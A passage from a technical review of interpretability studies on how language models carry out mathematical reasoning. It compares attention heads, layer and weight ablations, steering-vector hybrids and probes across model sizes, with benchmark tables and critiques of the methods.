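| Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions | 34 | middle to late layers |
| Reinforcement learning on the same collection of problems | 19 | no particular layers |
| Reinforcement learning on GSM8K | 20 | no particular layers |

During supervised fine-tuning, about half of the new heads appeared within the first 100 steps, and most stayed. During reinforcement learning, heads entered and left the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues describe this as a search that tries out heads and keeps the useful ones. The contrast was weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where reinforcement learning also brought in many heads after 500 steps.

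A "new" head is one whose estimated importance has passed a cutoff, although the head and its weights existed before the training. The circuits also depend on the choice of prompts. For a reasoning model, the original prompt contained the opening of its own answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the corrupted prompt contained an opening from the starting model, such as "To determine". The circuits may therefore partly reflect which style of answer a model continues, and only partly how it solves the problem.

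Park and colleagues then zeroed the output of 5 to 10 heads in DeepSeek's distilled models. For comparison, they also zeroed heads found only in the starting model's circuit and heads from a circuit for TriviaQA, a test of factual recall. AMC is the easier qualifying contest for AIME.

| Model | Heads disabled | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
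| | New reasoning heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| | Starting model's heads | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| | TriviaQA heads | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| | New reasoning heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |
| | Starting model's heads | 53.3% | 43.3% | 37.3% | 83.1% |
| | TriviaQA heads | 50.0% | 50.0% | 34.3% | 79.5% |

In the smaller model, disabling the new heads lowered the score by one problem on AIME 2024 and three on AIME 2025. Disabling the starting model's heads did more harm on GPQA and AMC, and disabling the TriviaQA heads destroyed performance on every benchmark. This is weak evidence that the new heads are specific to reasoning. In the larger model, disabling any of the three groups raised the AIME 2024 score by 10 to 13 points. Some heads may interfere with reasoning, as Park and colleagues suggest, but a gain of three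 or four problems out of 30 could also be chance.

The result also depends on how the heads are disabled. A small trial on AMC replaced each disabled head's output with its average instead of zero. The score then fell from about 60% to about 50%, whether the disabled heads were reasoning heads or the starting model's heads.

Disabling the heads that had appeared during supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect. It cut scores on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to zero, on AMC from 38.5% to 0.05% and on a set of MATH problems from 56% to 0.1%. But the baseline scores are those of the model before fine-tuning. If Park and colleagues removed the heads from that model, it already depended on them before the training that supposedly produced them.

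Park and colleagues took attention heads that had appeared during reinforcement learning on GSM8K and changed their strength in the starting model. Amplifying them by 30% lowered AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 3.3% and raised MATH from 56% to 60.2%. Halving them also lowered AIME to 3.3% and raised MATH to 63%. These results are puzzling because, if stronger reasoning heads simply meant better reasoning, amplifying and halving them would have opposite effects.

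They also studied Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without a period of written thinking. It solved 80% of AIME 2024 with thinking and 30% without, yet every head in the circuit for thinking was also in the larger circuit for answering without it. Disabling some of the larger circuit's additional heads raised the score without thinking to 36.6%, still far below 80%. Most of the difference in this model seems to come from the text it writes before answering, since the same heads are available either way.

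### Removing whole layers

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set every matrix in one layer to zero, so the layer added nothing to the vector passing through it. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested four versions of each model: base, instruction-tuned, distilled and trained by reinforcement learning.

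Nepal and colleagues found that a few layers mattered much more than the others for mathematics. Removing a critical layer (layer 23 in Qwen, layers 15 and 18 in Llama) reduced accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were only 10% to 30%. When one of the first layers was removed, the models stopped producing coherent text at all.

The critical layers were the same in all four versions of each model. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates this structure and later training leaves it in place. The importance of these layers therefore cannot by itself explain the gain from reasoning training, because the base model depends on them too. Layer 23 of Qwen is also outside layers 12 to 18, the block that Lee, Yu and colleagues copied from a reasoning model with some success.

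The comparison with TriviaQA is also flawed because a trivia answer is a few words long, while a math solution has many steps. Even a small loss of accuracy per step would lower math scores much more than trivia scores, so a layer that helps slightly with every kind of text could look critical for mathematics. Qwen's fluent writing without layer 23 does not rule this out, because fluent text can contain many small errors.

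A multiple-choice test avoids most of this difficulty, and on such a test no layer seems critical. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) removed layers from the same Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on MathQA, a set of multiple-choice math problems. No removal lowered accuracy by more than about 6 percentage points, and the losses were spread over early and middle layers. This fits the explanation from length, although the losses would also be smaller if the model did poorly on MathQA to begin with.

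Nepal and colleagues offer a different explanation. They grouped the vectors for all the tokens in a long math prompt and compared the groups at each layer with those at the first. The groups changed most at layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, close to the critical layers, but hardly changed in a prompt of trivia questions. These layers may relate different kinds of token to each other, such as numbers and operators. Nepal and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and it used a single combined prompt for each task.

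There is better evidence of specific damage in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (2025), because it tests both directions. It identified layers, heads and neurons that were more active in factual recall, and others that were more active in linguistic puzzles:

| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall components | −15% | −2% |
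| Reasoning components | −3% | −14% |
| Random components, same number | −2% | −2% |

Removing each group of components harmed its own task, but harmed the other task only about as much as removing random components did. Length alone would not produce this pattern, since a task that is simply more fragile should suffer more from any damage. But the model kept most of its accuracy on the puzzles, so it must use other components for them too. The puzzles are also a narrow sample of reasoning.

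### Weights that matter only for mathematics

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, worked with individual weights in five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They gave each weight a score:

importance = | weight | × size of the activity that it multiplies

Each weight's score is its size multiplied by the size of the activity it acts on. A weight of 0.5 acting on activity of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 acting on activity of size 0.1 scores only 0.2. The researchers collected the weights that scored highest on math problems, then dropped from that set any that also scored highly on a general test, either MMLU or the reading comprehension test RACE.

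In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the method selected between 1.5% and 1.8% of all weights, or roughly 20 million. Setting them to zero removed nearly all the model's ability to solve GSM8K problems. Scores on MMLU and RACE fell about as much as when Christ and colleagues set the same number of random weights to zero. Without the method's second step, removing the top-scoring weights for mathematics ruined the model's performance on every test.

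GSM8K requires written solutions and the two general tests do not, so length could again explain part of the contrast. But Christ and colleagues also tried tests they had not used to choose the weights. Performance collapsed on all three math tests, including the multiple-choice MathQA, but mostly held up on five others, including tests of dialogue and everyday common sense that require some reasoning. The selected weights therefore seem specific to mathematics rather than involved in reasoning generally. They might handle numbers, notation or the format of worked solutions.

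Multiplying the weights by 1.1, or by 1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter model, raised performance across the models by 4% to 17% on GSM8K and by 5% to 35% on MATH. Christ and colleagues report the best result from several sizes of selection, so these gains look somewhat larger than they would in a single planned test. The GSM8K figures also come from only 200 problems.

With two different samples of at least 100 example problems, the method selected about 95% of the same weights. These were spread almost evenly through the layers, and Christ and colleagues infer that mathematical ability is not concentrated in a few layers. Some of this evenness comes from the method, which takes the same percentage of top-scoring weights from every layer before it discards the general ones, so it is not strong evidence against the critical layers that Nepal and colleagues report. Removing 2% of the weights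 throughout a model is also a different kind of damage from removing one entire layer, and a model could be vulnerable to both.

### Abilities that base models already have

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to make a base model reason without changing any weights. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, they built hybrids in which a base model writes the answer and a reasoning model determines when to steer it.

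In one study, researchers first sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories by the model's internal activity. Typical categories are checking a result, going back to an earlier step and setting a smaller goal. For each category, they trained a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the base model's internal vector at a layer about a third of the way through the model. They adjusted the steering vector until the base model chose the same next token as the reasoning model more often.

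To solve a new problem, the hybrid has both models predict each next token. If they agree, it writes that token. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activity determines the category, and the matching vector steers the base model. With models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid steered the base model at only 5% to 12% of tokens.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the gap between base model and reasoning model each hybrid closed. Across GSM8K, MATH500 and another set of MATH problems, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of it for four models trained by reinforcement learning. They report 11% for distillation. Their detailed results average 8% for the four distilled models, or 11% if QwQ-32B, which had both kinds of training, is included. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation also teaches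 new ones.

Their controls support part of this claim. On GSM8K and MATH500, steering with a random category instead of the right one closed only 20% to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method. Random vectors made the model worse. The vectors therefore carry useful information, and choosing the right one closes more of the gap.

Still, the hybrid relies heavily on the reasoning model, which runs alongside it and identifies every place where the base model's choice would differ. The steering vectors were also trained on the reasoning model's text. A high score shows that the base model can continue well after being steered in a few places, which is weaker than showing that it could already perform each operation. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores for distillation could come from limits in how they trained the vectors. A distilled model imitates a teacher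 whose style differs from the base model's, and a handful of vectors may be too few to capture that difference.

Some of the grading also looks generous. The reported MATH500 score for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model is 93.4%, as judged by another language model, but *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* measured 84.9%. Using the lower score would raise the share recovered on that test only from 6% to 9%, so the main contrast would remain.

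Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as State Transition*, tested whether training changes the information a model has about a problem before it starts to write. They compared seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answer from a model's internal vector after it had read the question. On true-or-false questions made from MATH problems, the probe was right 64.9% of the time for the pretrained model and 53.7% for a model with random weights, which is close to guessing. The pretrained model therefore had some information about the answer before writing anything.

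Further training added little to the probe's accuracy. On the hardest true-or-false logic puzzles, the best of the other six versions gained 2 points in probe accuracy and 30 points in the accuracy of written answers. On the MATH questions, the gains were 11 and 49 points. The probe's result before the model started writing was also a poor predictor of whether the written answer would be right. The two matched much more closely when the probe was applied after the chain of thought.

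Part of the gain in written answers comes from better formatting. The gain on true-or-false questions was 49 points, so the base model scored at most 51%, about what guessing gives. On the version with answer options, the gain was 54 points, so the base model scored below 46%, while always choosing the most frequent option scores 50%. The base model must often have failed to give an answer in a usable form, even when it had some information about the right one.

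Zhang and colleagues then gave the distilled model's chain of thought to an instruction-tuned model, whose internal vectors became much like the distilled model's own. Rows of dots, repetitions of the question and solutions to unrelated problems did not help, so the content of the steps mattered, not just the additional computation. Even the base model's vectors became more informative when it was given steps written by DeepSeek's R1.

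This agrees with the view that base models can use good reasoning when it is provided, but it does not show that they could have produced that reasoning themselves. A chain of thought may also come close to stating the answer, which makes the probe's task easier. The two studies' findings on reinforcement learning also do not fully agree. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, distilled models outperformed the model trained only by reinforcement learning, both in written answers and in what the probe could read. This result is consistent with distillation adding more to a model than reinforcement learning does.

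### The same kinds of heads at different sizes

If larger models reasoned better because they had a component that smaller ones lack, researchers should be able to find it by comparing circuits. Heads in separately trained models do not match by position, so researchers compare what the heads do.

Tigges and colleagues did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each saved at 154 points in training. Besides the sentences about John and Mary, they used three other simple tasks:

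- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name
- making a verb agree with its subject
- completing a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year

All the models except the smallest ended training with about the same performance on these tasks and used the same kinds of heads. Induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, developed after about 2 billion training tokens at most sizes. Name-mover heads developed after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Both kinds appeared within the first 3% of training, about when the models learned the tasks that depend on them.

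Larger models did not always learn faster. On the sentences about John and Mary, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million model. Tigges and colleagues suspect that there is a limit to how quickly the heads can develop, whatever the model's size.

Individual heads sometimes changed roles during training while the overall method stayed the same, so it is risky to attribute an ability to a particular head.

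Larger models had larger circuits, which may help explain why Park and colleagues' removals had so little effect at 7 billion parameters. Five to ten heads are 1.5% to 3% of the heads in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but about 0.6% to 1.3% of the 784 in the larger one. If more heads contribute to the same computation, removing a few should matter less. A fair comparison between sizes would remove the same proportion of each circuit.

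The widest comparison within one family comes from the hybrids of Venhoff and colleagues. All four of these reasoning models came from Qwen2.5 base models through the same project's reinforcement learning:

| Parameters | MATH500: base | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Share of gap closed | Average over three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% | 95% |
| 1.5 billion | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% | 81% |
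| 7 billion | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% | 62% |
| 32 billion | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 68% |

Steering recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning at every size, but the part of the MATH500 gain it missed grew from 0.4 points in the smallest model to 14 in the largest. Larger models may learn more that is new from reinforcement learning, or a few vectors may capture less of what they do. The distilled models showed the opposite trend. Steering recovered almost none of their gain at 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, but nearly 20% at 14 and 32 billion. Venhoff and colleagues think that larger base models can already do more of what the teacher demonstrates. However, the two smaller distilled models were built on different kinds of base model from the two larger ones, so size is not the only difference.

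The hybrids show what a model can do when steered, but they do not identify the heads or weights responsible, or show that the same components are at work at each size. Venhoff and colleagues found the categories separately for every model, and a steering vector affects everything in the later layers at once.

### How far these studies reach

The studies that identify components most precisely use the smallest models or the easiest tasks:

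| Study | What it examined | Model sizes | Hardest material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Circuits | 70 million to 2.8 billion | Completing short sentences |
| Christ and colleagues | Individual weights | 1 to 8 billion | MATH |
| Nepal and colleagues | Whole layers | 7 and 8 billion | MATH500 |
| Park and colleagues | Attention heads | 1 to 8 billion | AIME and GPQA |
| Zhang and colleagues | Internal vectors | 1.5 to 8 billion | MATH and logic puzzles |
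| Venhoff and colleagues | Steering vectors | 0.5 to 32 billion | MATH500 |

The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, but the study that includes it did not examine heads or neurons. The largest model whose heads were studied has 8 billion. Companies' most capable models are absent because outside researchers cannot disable parts of a model without access to its weights.

None of these studies traces a component through a measured threshold in reasoning. Hsiao and Dutta compare attention maps from a model below their proposed threshold and one above it, but they use only one problem, and the two models come from different families. Tigges and colleagues follow attention heads as abilities appear during training, but on tasks that nearly all their models learn. Baherwani and colleagues probably come closest. They link sudden gains to the learning of particular attention patterns,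 but their number-repetition task requires copying and hardly any reasoning.

The Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters would be a good first pair to compare, because only the larger one scored clearly above chance on some of the harder logic problems. Researchers could find the circuit that the larger model uses for these problems and look for heads that perform the same function in the smaller one. If the smaller model lacks those heads, they may be part of what the additional parameters provide. If it has them and still fails, it is more likely that its individual steps are unreliable or that it can't complete enough of them. The experiment would also need several training runs at each size, since a head could be missing by chance.
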